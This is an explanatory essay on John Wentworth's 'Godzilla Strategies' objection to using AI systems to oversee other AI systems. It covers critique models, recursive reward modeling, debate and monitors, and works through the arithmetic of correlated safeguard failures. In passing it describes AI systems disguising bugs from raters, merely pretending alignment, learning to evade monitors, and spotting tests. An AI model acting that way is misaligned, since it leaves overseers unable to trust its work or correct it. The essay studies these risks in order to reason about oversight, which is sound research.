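# The objection that using AI systems to oversee AI systems is inherently unstable

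## Why developers want AI systems to check other AI systems

Companies that build advanced AI systems need some way to tell whether those systems do what their developers intend. The work of making them do so is called alignment, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. For a long time, people checked a system by reading what it wrote and judging whether it was any good. That stops working when the output is too long or too difficult for a person to judge, so since at least 2018 researchers have proposed using other AI systems to help. One system might point out mistakes in another's work, argue against it in front of a human judge, or monitor it and alert people to problems. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they are meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge unaided. The word "overseer" covers both an AI system that does the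 judging and a person who judges with an AI's help.

In June 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a short essay, *Godzilla Strategies*, that plans of this kind are brittle, because the part that fails is the part people rely on to notice failures. He took the name from a comic rant by the computer scientist James Mickens about asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Whether Wentworth is right depends a good deal on the plan, since plans differ in who makes the final judgement and in how much the AI can do on its own.

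### Training from human feedback

All of these plans start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer begins with a language model, a system trained on a large amount of writing to continue text, and has it produce several answers to the same request. A person picks the answer they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would favour. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

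Developers use a reward model to save labour, since people can't grade every trial answer in a training run. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that roughly 50,000 human comparisons supported some 300,000 training episodes for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times larger that lacked this training, and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into the original GPT-3.

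Training a reward model on human judgments depends on those judgments being right. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for software to run its pharmacy and gets 200,000 lines of code, including a bug that doubles a dose under a rare combination of orders. The rater runs the program, tries a dozen prescriptions, reads a few files, finds nothing wrong, and approves it. The reward model then learns to score similar programs highly, and the bug isn't penalized because the rater missed it.

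The damage can grow over many rounds of training. Training rewards programs that raters approve, which include both correct programs and programs with errors where raters don't look. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said that RLHF trains a system to avoid mistakes humans would find. The system may learn exactly that rule, he said, when developers wanted it to avoid anything it knows to be a mistake. A rater could not tell a system that follows its developers' intent from one that only pretends to.

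Hiring more raters or giving them more time helps only up to a point. As Leike put it, "humans don't scale with AI progress". AI help seems like the obvious remedy, because if an assistant reports that line 131,402 mishandles the dose, the rater can check that line instead of all 200,000.

Developers who want AI systems to check other AI systems hope that judging work is easier than doing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks that matter, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a bare yes or no, which may be as hard to judge as the question is to answer because it gives an evaluator almost nothing to work with. They thought that asking for an explanation as well would usually make judging the easier task again.

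### Five arrangements

The most modest arrangement is the critique model, an AI trained to point out flaws in another AI's output for a human judge. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built one for summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. Raters who saw its comments found about 50% more flaws in machine-written summaries than raters who didn't. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code, and OpenAI announced that it was starting to use such critics in its raters' ordinary work. The critic can only write comments, and the person makes the final judgement and can ignore them. But the comments do steer the rater's attention, and in the pharmacy case the critic could let the bug through just by not commenting on one line.

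In recursive reward modeling, each trained agent helps people evaluate the next one, which does harder tasks. People train the first agent on tasks they can judge unaided. In an example from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, agent A summarises sections of the code that agent B has written and flags bugs in it. Once B is trained, it helps people evaluate agent C, which is more capable still. OpenAI tried a single step of this process with books. A rater who hasn't read a book can judge a summary of it with the help of chapter summaries that a model wrote.

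A person still gives the verdict at each stage, and the AI helpers only report to that person. But as the process continues, the person relies more on those reports to understand the work, and each new helper is trained with the previous one's assistance. If helper A habitually misses one kind of bug, B's training won't penalize that bug, and B will then help judge C. OpenAI listed this among the limitations of its own approach, noting that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

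*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't survey every possible destination, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a point small enough to settle. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues called central and left to experiment.

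They also worked out which questions a weak judge could settle in principle. Suppose the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle only the questions in the class P. If an AI may offer evidence x for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then answer with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", and each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory.

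Counting the prime numbers below some enormous x shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered the comparison only as an analogy. In practice, the judges are people and the debaters are trained systems that may not play perfectly.

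The debaters can only make statements, and in principle a human judge makes the final decision. The original 2018 proposal allows two exceptions. To save human time, a learned predictor of human verdicts could judge most of the training debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate or a judge, unless its operators choose to hold a debate. Researchers are still testing versions of debate. In the experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater argues for an assigned statement for three rounds and may not concede, whereas debaters in the original proposal chose their own answers and could resign.

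An AI monitor watches another system at work and either raises an alarm or stops it. If it only raises an alarm, a person investigates and decides what to do. If its output goes straight to an off switch, no person is involved in the decision. A reader who commented on Wentworth's essay described a very restricted monitor of the second kind, whose only output is a single bit that determines whether a machine shuts the other AI down. The reader suggested that in practice several monitors might each output a level of worry between 0 and 1, with a shutdown if any one level passed a high threshold or several passed a lower one. A monitor restricted in this way can do little harm by its own action beyond shutting down a system that was behaving well.

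An AI has far more discretion when its job is to help build its successor. The ambitious form of this is the automated alignment researcher, an AI that does the research meant to make later AIs act as intended. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to build one, led by Jan Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, describes the plan, which was to build a trustworthy alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years.

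This AI researcher could think up methods, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, and people would review its work and decide what to adopt. The reviewers would face the pharmacy problem again, but this time the work would shape the next AI system, and a flaw they miss may leave that system misaligned.

### OpenAI's plan and the order of events in 2022

On 24 August 2022 OpenAI published a plan that combined several of these ideas. The first part was to train AI systems with human feedback, which OpenAI did not expect to be enough to align artificial general intelligence. The second was to train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, based mainly on recursive reward modeling. The third was to train AI systems to do alignment research, which OpenAI hoped would produce a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can.

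Wentworth's essay reads like an answer to this plan, but it appeared on 11 June 2022, more than two months before the plan did. Leike had already put forward the third pillar on 29 March, in a post called "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. "A minimal viable product for alignment" proposed that people need not solve alignment once and for all if they can build an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research. Another of Leike's posts from the same day made the case for AI-assisted human feedback. Wentworth's essay mentions neither Leike nor OpenAI.

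On 13 June, two days after Wentworth's essay, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) announced the work of Saunders and colleagues. The August plan followed, and on 5 December Leike published his answers to common objections, arguing mainly that people can get useful research out of AI systems as long as they can evaluate it. He addressed several criticisms of recursive reward modeling and of automated research but did not mention Wentworth's essay, so his post responds to it only where the two happen to discuss the same arguments.

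Wentworth objected to a class of proposals, and his opening examples are one AI overseeing another, two AIs debating, and a "maybe-somewhat-aligned" AI helping to design the next. When a commenter pressed him on what exactly he objected to, he narrowed this a little, writing that he mostly meant strategies in which one AI saving us from another is the primary mechanism of alignment. He gave as an example most of the strategies in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a catalogue of the main ideas then in circulation. One of the eleven is a debate between a model and a copy of itself before a human judge, with tools that let each debater inspect the other's internal workings. A Godzilla strategy in Wentworth's sense is therefore a plan whose main protection against one poorly understood AI is another. A plan that merely includes an AI checker behind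 other defences does not obviously qualify.

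## The objection: when the checker fails, nobody notices

Wentworth's title refers to a joke about computer chips in *The Slow Winter* (Mickens, 2013). John, a chip designer at Intel, keeps shrinking transistors until they are so small that they switch state at random and leak voltage. He finds several papers that propose letting software detect the faulty computations and run them again. He likes the idea until he remembers that software barely works even on sound hardware. Mickens writes that asking software to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to hold off Mega-Godzilla, which "DOES NOT LEAD TO RISING PROPERTY VALUES IN TOKYO". John would do better to stop shrinking transistors.

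In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth imagines that the mayor of Tokyo's researchers want to summon Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. They explain at length how their safeguards will keep the city standing, and the mayor can't think of a problem they have left out. Wentworth thinks the mayor obviously shouldn't conclude that Tokyo is safe, and that he is right to refuse even if he can't say what is wrong with the plan.

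There is a sensible thought behind this, though it may sound like a licence to ignore arguments. Failing to find a flaw in a plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound if a flawed one would probably have looked fine too. Suppose the mayor starts out 95% sure that any plan of this sort has a fatal flaw, and suppose he would overlook such a flaw 80% of the time. After looking and finding nothing, he should still be about 94% sure that the plan is fatally flawed. Had he started at 50%, the same search would have brought him down only to 44%. His conclusion depends mostly on how suspicious he was at the start, and with Godzilla it is easy to start at 95%. Several of Wentworth's readers didn't think he had shown that an AI critic deserves the same suspicion.

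### Why a list of known failures can mislead

Alignment researchers do discuss ways for AI oversight to fail, and Wentworth gives three examples. One AI may end up much more powerful than the other. The two may make an acausal agreement, cooperating without exchanging messages because each can work out what the other would do. Or they may settle into a Nash equilibrium that is bad for people, where neither AI can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

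He thinks such lists are useful for guiding technical research, but he worries that people who read them start to believe, perhaps without realising it, that a scheme would work if it dealt with everything on the list.

In the pharmacy software example, the developers might list three reasons an AI critic could miss the dosing bug: it has seen too little pharmacy code, the program is too long for it to read at once, or the AI that wrote the program disguised the bug. They spend a year fixing all three, but the critic still misses the bug because two hospitals in the group write dates in a different order, which nobody had considered. The developers have made real progress on their list, but they can't tell from that progress how many reasons they left out.

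Wentworth's imagined researcher eventually loses patience and demands, reasonably, that he at least say how the plan would fail. Wentworth can't say what will trigger the failure, but he does explain what happens afterwards.

### The argument step by step

Without the monsters, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Something will go wrong that the planners did not foresee.
2. In a plan of this kind, people depend on an AI to notice problems, and that AI may be the part that has failed.
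3. People cannot correct an error that nobody has noticed.
4. So the plan fails badly at its first surprise.

Wentworth's only real support for the claim that something unforeseen will go wrong is that nothing ever goes exactly according to plan. The claim hardly needs more support, but it is also true of bridges and airliners, so his argument depends mainly on the claim that people rely on the AI to notice when something goes wrong.

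As stated, the conclusion is too strong for the premises, because some unexpected failures are obvious. A monitor might crash, or raise so many false alarms that its operators investigate. Other failures have effects that people can see without any AI. If the pharmacy software doubles a dose, a nurse may notice the wrong number of tablets, or a patient may fall ill and the hospital may trace the cause. That is terrible for the patient, but the hospital can still repair the program.

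The premises do support the weaker conclusion that the plan fails at the first surprise that stays hidden and matters. This is still worrying over a long enough period. If one surprise in ten stays hidden, the chance that at least one of twenty independent surprises stays hidden is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

How badly the plan then fails depends on what the overseen AI can do before anyone finds out. One commenter on the essay made this point by asking what "goes wrong" means. People may well recover if the AI starts to behave dangerously and they manage to shut it off, but not if it kills everyone. Wentworth writes as though we should expect the AI to kill everyone, but that follows from the four steps only if we also assume that the overseen AI is powerful enough to do irreversible harm before the harm becomes visible. Many people who work on alignment accept this assumption about future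 systems, though it isn't true of a model that summarises short stories.

### One AI oversees another, two debate, one builds the next

Wentworth applies the argument to three arrangements in quick succession, a sentence for each. It fits some of them better than others.

Wentworth says that when one AI oversees another, errors aren't recoverable, because people use AI assistance to notice problems they can't notice without it. But a person with enough time could score the answers that a reward model scores, so the developer can have people check a few hundred of its verdicts each week. If an overseer goes wrong in a way people can recognise, the errors will show up in the sample. Wentworth's argument applies to problems that the people checking the sample would also miss.

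The overseer can make two kinds of mistake, and only one is hidden. If it raises a false alarm about line 131,402 of a pharmacy program, a programmer can check that line. If it misses a bug, the programmer gets no alert, just as he would if the program were fine.

Wentworth's argument is harder to apply to two AIs in a debate. He calls errors unrecoverable because people depend on "the AIs themselves" to notice problems, but in a debate those AIs have opposed interests. If Alice makes a mistake, Bob can win by pointing it out, so a single surprise that affects only Alice shouldn't break the arrangement. For the mistake to pass unnoticed, something else has to go wrong as well. Bob may share Alice's blind spot, which is plausible when he is a copy of her, as in one of Hubinger's eleven proposals. He may have some reason to keep quiet, or he may give the right objection and fail to convince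 the judge. Any of these could happen, but Wentworth needs to show that they will, and the four steps don't do that.

His argument is strongest when one AI (the parent) helps to build the next (the child). If developers had better ways to detect misalignment in the child, he says, they would already have used them on the parent. Suppose the parent passes all ten of the developers' tests and then helps to build the child. If the parent has a fault that none of the tests can detect, the child may inherit it, and running the same tests on the child won't reveal it.

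A commenter replied that the parent might be aligned but incompetent, while the child is more competent and misaligned. Developers wouldn't build the child unless they expected it to be more capable. It is then easy to imagine checks that the parent would pass and the child would fail. One such check might leave each system unsupervised with a badly secured server. The parent doesn't break in, because it is aligned, but the child does. The developers have learned something about the child from a test the parent passed, and if they ran it before releasing the child, they can start again.

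This refutes Wentworth's sentence if one takes it literally, but it is weaker as a defence of the plan. The commenter assumes that the parent is aligned, whereas Wentworth described it as "maybe-somewhat-aligned", and the developers' doubt about the parent was the original problem. A more capable child may also be better at recognising that the unlocked server is a test. The reply therefore shows that some misaligned children would get caught, but not that the dangerous ones would.

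Another commenter objected that any sensible person would start with a Tokyo policeman rather than Godzilla. The policeman is a roughly normal human with whom people can reach some understanding, and he would help produce a slightly more powerful policeman who does what he wants. Repeating this enough times would give Tokyo a super-police force that is still on its side. Otherwise, the process would stop partway, when an officer who is still aligned reports that the next one would be a Godzilla and he doesn't know how to avoid it.

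Wentworth pictured a chain of 100 creatures from policeman to Godzilla, each trying to keep the next in check, with the mayor giving orders at the policeman's end. He objected that this just added a hundred levels at which something could go wrong. The arithmetic supports him if there is only one chain and a broken link goes unnoticed. If each link holds with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 100 hold with a probability of about 37%. But he didn't address the officer who stops the process. If such an officer can tell when the task is beyond him, the chain can end safely. How often that would happen depends on the AI systems and can't be worked out from the analogy.

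### What Wentworth conceded

Wentworth kept the essay short on purpose and expected to do much of the arguing in the comments, where he defended a narrower claim than the essay's tone suggests. When a reader disputed that every such plan must be brittle, he wrote that Godzilla plans are brittle "by default". In his view, a plan stops being brittle only if some other part of it does the hard part of alignment, and adding an AI overseer to that plan would probably be viable. So he objects to AI oversight as the primary mechanism.

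Wentworth's main example of something that could make a plan robust is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. With good enough tools, people might see directly what a system is trying to do. Wentworth thought such tools could take a plan from "close to zero chance of working" to "close to 100%". But he said the tools would then supply all the robustness, and people could do basically the same things without the second AI. The second AI would add little and might do harm by complicating the arrangement.

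He may be too quick here. A large language model contains billions of numbers, and tools that reveal what they do could produce far more material than people can read. People might then need an AI to go through it, and the AI would be doing work they couldn't do themselves.

Wentworth considered one version of this, in which developers train one "magic black box" to report on what is happening inside another. He counted it as a Godzilla strategy. If the reporting box fails, nothing in the plan would reveal the failure. He thought that training many boxes to detect different things wouldn't really fix this, because they would tend to fail together. This could happen without the overseen AI deceiving them. If it began to think in a new way, for instance by starting to plan towards goals, detectors trained on its old way of thinking could all go wrong at once.

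He took a different view of using AI systems as research assistants. Such a plan "does have problems", he wrote, but it is "basically not a Godzilla plan", because the usual brittleness doesn't really apply with a human in the loop.

This is hard to reconcile with the essay, because Wentworth counts debate as a Godzilla strategy even though it also has a human in the loop. A human's presence therefore can't be enough for the exemption. He probably means a human who understands the work well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. A researcher who asks an AI for a proof and checks every line meets that condition, but one who asks for a 300-page research programme and skims the summary does not. On this reading, the exemption covers far less of OpenAI's third pillar than it seems to, because much of the research that OpenAI hoped to automate would be hard for people to judge.

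Wentworth made another concession when a commenter brought up error-correcting hardware. He replied that engineers' error-correcting codes come from a very good theory of how information is stored and transmitted, developed by the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming. An equivalent for alignment would be a method that provably detects any two errors and corrects any one, with overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the size of what it protects. If people had a theory that strong and had tested it in practice, he would be far more optimistic about having one AI oversee another somewhere in the process.

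### Whether safe AIs can help enough

In August 2022, two months after the essay, Eli's *Utilizing AI for alignment* returned to the subject of research assistants. It summarises a conversation with Wentworth, who noted that his remarks were off-the-cuff and that he doesn't always endorse such remarks on reflection. Eli pointed out that alignment researchers already used AI whenever they searched Google, which relied on a language model called BERT, and that this made them more productive. Wentworth agreed that weak AIs could help some, but he doubted whether people could build "non-scary" AIs that help enough to solve the problem.

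Eli thought it fairly likely that non-scary AIs could contribute at least half of the productivity in alignment research. Wentworth replied that doubling productivity was very unlikely to determine whether people solved alignment, because they would either solve it or miss by a factor of more than ten.

The two figures are closer than they look, because if AIs do a share s of the work while people put in the same effort as before, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output doubles if AIs do half the work and rises tenfold if they do 90%. Eli basically accepted Wentworth's point about the doubling. He said that handing over 90% or more didn't feel that crazy, but he put it at less than even odds. He was also less hopeful than Wentworth about plans that don't rely on AI. Wentworth agreed that these were the cruxes.

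The essay's objection was that an AI could fail without anyone noticing. This second objection is that even a perfectly safe AI may not be worth much. Together they are a problem for supporters of AI oversight, because an assistant strong enough to help may be too strong for people to trust. But the second objection rests on a guess about how far people are from solving alignment, and Wentworth gave no evidence in the conversation for a gap of ten or more.

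Wentworth used the Tokyo line again in December 2023, in *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, where he remarks that it seems to be a common intuition among the public about artificial general intelligence. He doesn't revise the earlier argument there, but he makes a prediction that bears on it. He expects that when safety tests raise red flags, the major AI companies will hold some meetings, adjust the model until the flags go away without removing the underlying problem, and release it anyway. He proposes making the companies legally liable for damage, so that they have a reason to hold a model back.

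If he is right about this, an error is recoverable only if it is noticed and someone is willing to act on it. An overseer could do its job flawlessly and report a serious problem, and the system could still go on sale days later.

### Is a guarded monster better than an unguarded one?

Wentworth expected many readers to reply that it is surely better to have Godzilla fight Mega-Godzilla than to leave Mega-Godzilla unchallenged. His answer was that "Tokyo still gets destroyed." He said that people who make this reply compare an unchallenged monster with the fight as the planners imagine it. In his view, they should compare the unchallenged monster with the realistic case, in which the plan has failed and monsters are rampaging anyway.

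A critic answered that this argument looks only at the worst case. The scheme might fail, but adding Godzilla could still lower the chance that Tokyo burns, even if the worst outcome is as bad as ever. Another critic compared the scheme to an army, which may lose but is still better than no army.

The critics are right on the narrow point. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without an overseer, c the chance that the overseer prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and a the extra risk the overseer adds. The chance of catastrophe with the overseer is roughly p(1 − c) + a, so the overseer helps whenever pc is greater than a. If p is 50%, and the overseer prevents one catastrophe in five and adds no risk, the chance falls to 40%. Anyone who says that Tokyo still gets destroyed is in effect assuming that c is zero.

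But a may not be zero. Wentworth pointed out in the comments that piling up safeguards reduces risk only if the safeguards can't themselves make failure more likely. In the discussion around *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* (2022), someone argued that having both aligned and misaligned AIs probably means a war between them, which might be worse for people than a single misaligned AI that might keep humans around because they were useful to it. This argument applies to an overseer with the power to fight, but hardly to one that can only write comments. Another commenter denied that an overseer must add to the danger, because with a fixed amount of computing power the choice is between two copies of monster A and one each of A and B, so there are two monsters either way.

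The overseer can also change what people do. The commenter who proposed a monitor wired to an off switch granted that someone might overestimate its protection and become more reckless. Suppose the developers in the example above feel reassured by their overseer and go ahead with a more capable system, for which p is 70%. The overseer still prevents one catastrophe in five, so the chance of catastrophe is now 56%, higher than before they had an overseer.

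Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone will build the dangerous AI anyway. One reader asked how good Wentworth's rule of thumb could be when Mechagodzilla is coming regardless. In that case, even a poor overseer is worth having. But developers who are still deciding whether to build the AI could decide against it, as Mickens advised John to do with his transistors. For them, an overseer that reduces the risk from 50% to 40% is a bad reason to go ahead. Wentworth's argument makes most sense as advice to those developers. Critics who took it as advice against ever adding an overseer had good grounds to reject it, although his sweeping language encouraged that reading.

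### Does the argument prove too much?

Some commenters thought one could use the same reasoning against any solution to any problem. One imagined an engineer trying to build a safe plane while somebody keeps telling him that it will crash if any part of his safety scheme fails. That warning is true of every plane, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to board.

Wentworth replied that he expected there to be much less brittle ways of dealing with Godzilla. People might learn what sends him into a frenzy, what puts him to sleep, how to steer him, and when tests on small lizards carry over to Godzilla. With enough such knowledge, they would have fallback options and many chances to recover from mistakes. A reader objected that this contradicted the essay, which treated clever schemes as something to dismiss. Wentworth said the key distinction was whether one understands the thing a clever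 method is meant to control.

That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about planes. Engineers know why planes stay up, and when one crashes they can usually find out what happened and change the next one. But the answer softens the advice to the mayor. He should refuse the plan because nobody in Tokyo understands Godzilla, so if his researchers came back with a tested theory of Godzilla, he should listen. Wentworth also said that recoverability is a useful test for plans in general, and that Godzilla strategies are a class of brittle plans that is especially easy to recognise. Safe planes pass that test, and some uses of AI might too.

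Other readers complained that the essay relied on its image to persuade. One called "Godzilla strategies" loaded language and asked whether people should refrain from summoning Batman because they might get Godzilla by mistake. The same reader thought that debaters and AI research helpers would be narrow systems that predict text, whereas people have no say in Godzilla's design and can't reason about its decisions. The description of narrow text predictors fit the language models of 2022 better than it fits agents that run programs and work for hours on their own. Another reader downvoted the essay, explaining that the intuition deserved some of a researcher's attention but not much, because Wentworth hadn't argued for giving it more. A third feared that if someone stretched a useful trick such as debate too far, everybody would come to associate it with Godzilla, and then nobody would use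 it even where it works.

The complaint about the image is largely fair. Godzilla is enormous and hostile, and he destroys buildings even when he wins. An AI that writes comments on code has none of these properties, but the four-step argument requires only that people depend on something to notice trouble and can't tell when it has stopped working.

A smoke alarm with a dead battery also fits that description. A sleeping family relies on the alarm because they won't smell the smoke in time, and if the battery died last month, nobody noticed. The usual remedy is a test button that someone should press now and then, and hardly anyone thinks families should do without alarms. The owner can also hold a smouldering match under the alarm to see whether it goes off. To test an AI overseer in the same way, developers need examples of known misbehaviour that resemble what a misaligned AI would really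 do. It is hard to make the examples realistic for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has foreseen.

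## The engineering reply: unreliable safeguards can still add up

If one smoke alarm in ten has a dead battery, and the failures are independent, then among houses with two alarms only one in a hundred will have both dead. Several commenters on *Godzilla Strategies* thought Wentworth had overlooked this. They said engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts, often by having one computer oversee another.

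### Computers that look after computers

The joke behind the essay's title is easy to rebut, because software does correct hardware errors. One commenter worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of storage products that depend on such correction. Similarly, the memory in many servers stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. If one bit flips, the extra bits identify which one, so the machine can flip it back. If two bits flip, the machine can detect the error but not locate it, and this company's machines then restart themselves. According to the commenter, storage engineers have become so good at correcting errors that each new generation of products uses hardware with a higher error rate than the last.

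Engineers can also calculate how often the protection will fail. Suppose a firm keeps its data on two identical disks, and needs a day to replace a broken disk and copy the data back. Each disk breaks about once in ten years, so one of the two breaks about every five years. The firm loses data only if the remaining disk also breaks during that one day, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,650. So it should lose data about once in 18,000 years.

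Another commenter replaced "AI" with "computer" in Wentworth's passage about overseers and found the result obviously wrong. Most small processors come with a watchdog, a second processor that restarts the main one if it stops responding, which is why a frozen phone sometimes reboots by itself. Some safety-critical systems run the same software on three or more computers and act only when all of them agree. If one disagrees, the system restarts it or shuts down safely. Engineers may also have a much simpler program check a route planned by a program too complicated for anyone to follow, using a list of requirements. A tiny chip on the power line can switch off a complicated system that has started to misbehave.

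In most of these examples, the overseer is far simpler than the thing it oversees. A watchdog only has to register whether the phone's main processor has responded lately, so it needs no model of what the phone is doing. Engineers can define "has stopped responding" exactly, but nobody can yet define "has started to pursue something its developers didn't intend" in a way that a tiny chip could test. An AI overseer has to be complicated because this failure is hard to recognise, which leaves the people relying on it with two systems they don't fully understand.

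### An overseer that can only pull the plug

The commenter from the storage company answered part of this with the one-bit monitor wired to an off switch. Even an overseer that nobody understands can't do much damage if its abilities are that limited. The commenter compared this to cutting off Godzilla's limbs and tying him to Mega-Godzilla with his jaws open around the larger monster's neck. He can only bite, so he can't flatten Tokyo after the fight.

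If the stronger AI misbehaves and the overseer misses it, people are no worse off than without the overseer, and they may still have other precautions. If the overseer catches the misbehaviour, people have at least some chance of finding out what went wrong and fixing it, which Wentworth said they couldn't do. The commenter concluded that the overseer was "strictly beneficial, minus implementation costs".

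That is nearly right, but it assumes that switching the other AI off is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems in which shutting down was safe. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much for too long, because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. A hospital that has handed its whole pharmacy to an AI may have no such backup. A false alarm there could stop patients from getting their medicine, and after two or three false alarms the staff would be tempted to make the overseer less sensitive.

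Developers' response to a correct alarm also matters. The commenter granted that if the overseer kept raising alarms, further training might just teach the new AI to evade detection. The commenter considered this a serious danger, but still better than the AI killing everyone the first time it went wrong.

A related problem arises even if no AI learns to evade anything. Imagine a company that trains AIs from scratch until one gets past its overseer. Suppose nine in ten of the AIs it trains are misaligned, and the overseer catches nine in ten of those and never raises a false alarm. Out of every hundred AIs, ten are aligned and ninety are misaligned, and nine of the misaligned ones get through. The chance that the company ends up with a misaligned AI is therefore 9 in 19, or about 47%. If only one in ten had been misaligned to begin with, the chance would be 1 in 91. The same overseer is therefore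 a good final check for a company that already knows how to make aligned AIs, but a company that doesn't know how would still have a large chance of ending up with a misaligned one.

### What a second safeguard is worth

The commenter who had listed the watchdogs also offered a calculation, in which an AI called Foo does the work and an AI called Bar checks it. Without Bar, the system fails whenever Foo does, but with Bar it fails only if both do. Bar can fail by missing the problem or by noticing it but not managing to tell anyone. So the chance that the system fails is the chance that Foo fails multiplied by the chance that Bar fails.

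If Foo fails in 1 case in 100 and Bar misses 1 in 10 of those failures, an undetected failure occurs in 1 case in 1,000. The commenter added that Bar can be more reliable than Foo if its job is narrow enough, and that Bar's breakdowns do no harm as long as Foo is working.

The multiplication is correct only if the second number is Bar's miss rate on the failures Foo produces. A checker may catch nine in ten typical errors and still be bad at catching Foo's. If Bar misses 9 in 10 of Foo's failures, 9 failures in 1,000 cases get through, compared with 10 if there were no checker. Bar still helps, but hardly enough to justify running it. The commenter said that the two probabilities "can be related in some way, but they don't have to be", and most of the disagreement is about how closely they are related for AI systems. An overseer's tendency to fail in the same cases as the system it oversees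 is called correlated failure.

Correlation also limits the gain from adding checkers. The storage engineer hoped that hundreds or thousands of poor safeguards might together give decent odds. If each misses one failure in ten independently of the rest, two together miss one in a hundred and three miss one in a thousand. But suppose that half of what a checker misses, 5% of all failures, is undetectable by any checker of the same design. Then a second checker reduces the share that gets through from 10% to about 5.3%, a third reduces it to just over 5%, and further checkers make almost no difference. A safeguard of a different design, even a worse one, would be more useful if it caught some of the remaining 5%.

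The same arithmetic settles part of the argument about the Tokyo policeman. Wentworth mocked the chain of a hundred levels, which holds only 37% of the time if each link holds 99% of the time. A commenter replied that he should "imagine more chains, often interlinked", since Tokyo surely has some corrupt police officers already and survives them. Suppose two officers watch at every level, and one honest officer is enough. If they go wrong independently, both fail at a given level once in 10,000 times, and all hundred levels hold 99% of the time, up from 37%. But if the partner of an officer who goes wrong has a 50% chance of going wrong too, the hundred levels hold only about 61% of the time. The reply works well against the claim that every added link makes things worse, but less well against the suspicion that the officers will fail together because they were all trained the same way.

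### The price of feeling safe

The figures for Foo and Bar also show how much extra recklessness it takes to cancel an overseer's benefit.

Without a checker, Foo fails about once in 100 tasks. If Bar misses one failure in ten, about one failure gets through in every 1,000 tasks, so the hospital would have to give Foo ten times as many equally dangerous tasks to cancel the benefit. If Bar misses nine in ten, about one failure gets through in every 111 tasks, and giving Foo about 11% more tasks would cancel the benefit. Hospital managers who have just bought a safety system could easily add that many without noticing.

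The worst case is that a hospital thinks it has the better checker when it has the worse one. Suppose the developers test Bar by planting ordinary mistakes in some code, and Bar finds nine out of ten. The managers conclude that Bar makes Foo ten times safer, so they take five times the risk, believing patients are still twice as safe as before. But Foo's own mistakes are different from the planted ones, and Bar misses nine in ten of them. For every 1,000 tasks the hospital used to hand over, it now lets 45 failures through, compared with 10 when it had no checker.

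This is consistent with the claim that a one-bit overseer can't directly make things worse, because in the example the managers make things worse by relying on a number that is accurate for planted mistakes. But anyone who sells or installs an overseer therefore needs to be clear about which failures it was tested on.

### Accidents and burglars

A third commenter thought the engineers had answered the wrong question. The commenter argued that redundancy works because parts usually break at random and for unrelated reasons, so it is rare for enough of them to break together.

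This assumption can fail even in ordinary engineering. Disks from the same batch tend to fail around the same time, and rebuilding the data after one failure puts extra strain on the remaining disks. Suppose that in the two-disk example, one breakdown in a hundred takes out both disks at once. A disk breaks every five years, so the firm loses data about once in 500 years, rather than once in 18,000 years as it expected. It probably overlooked these joint failures when it made its plans.

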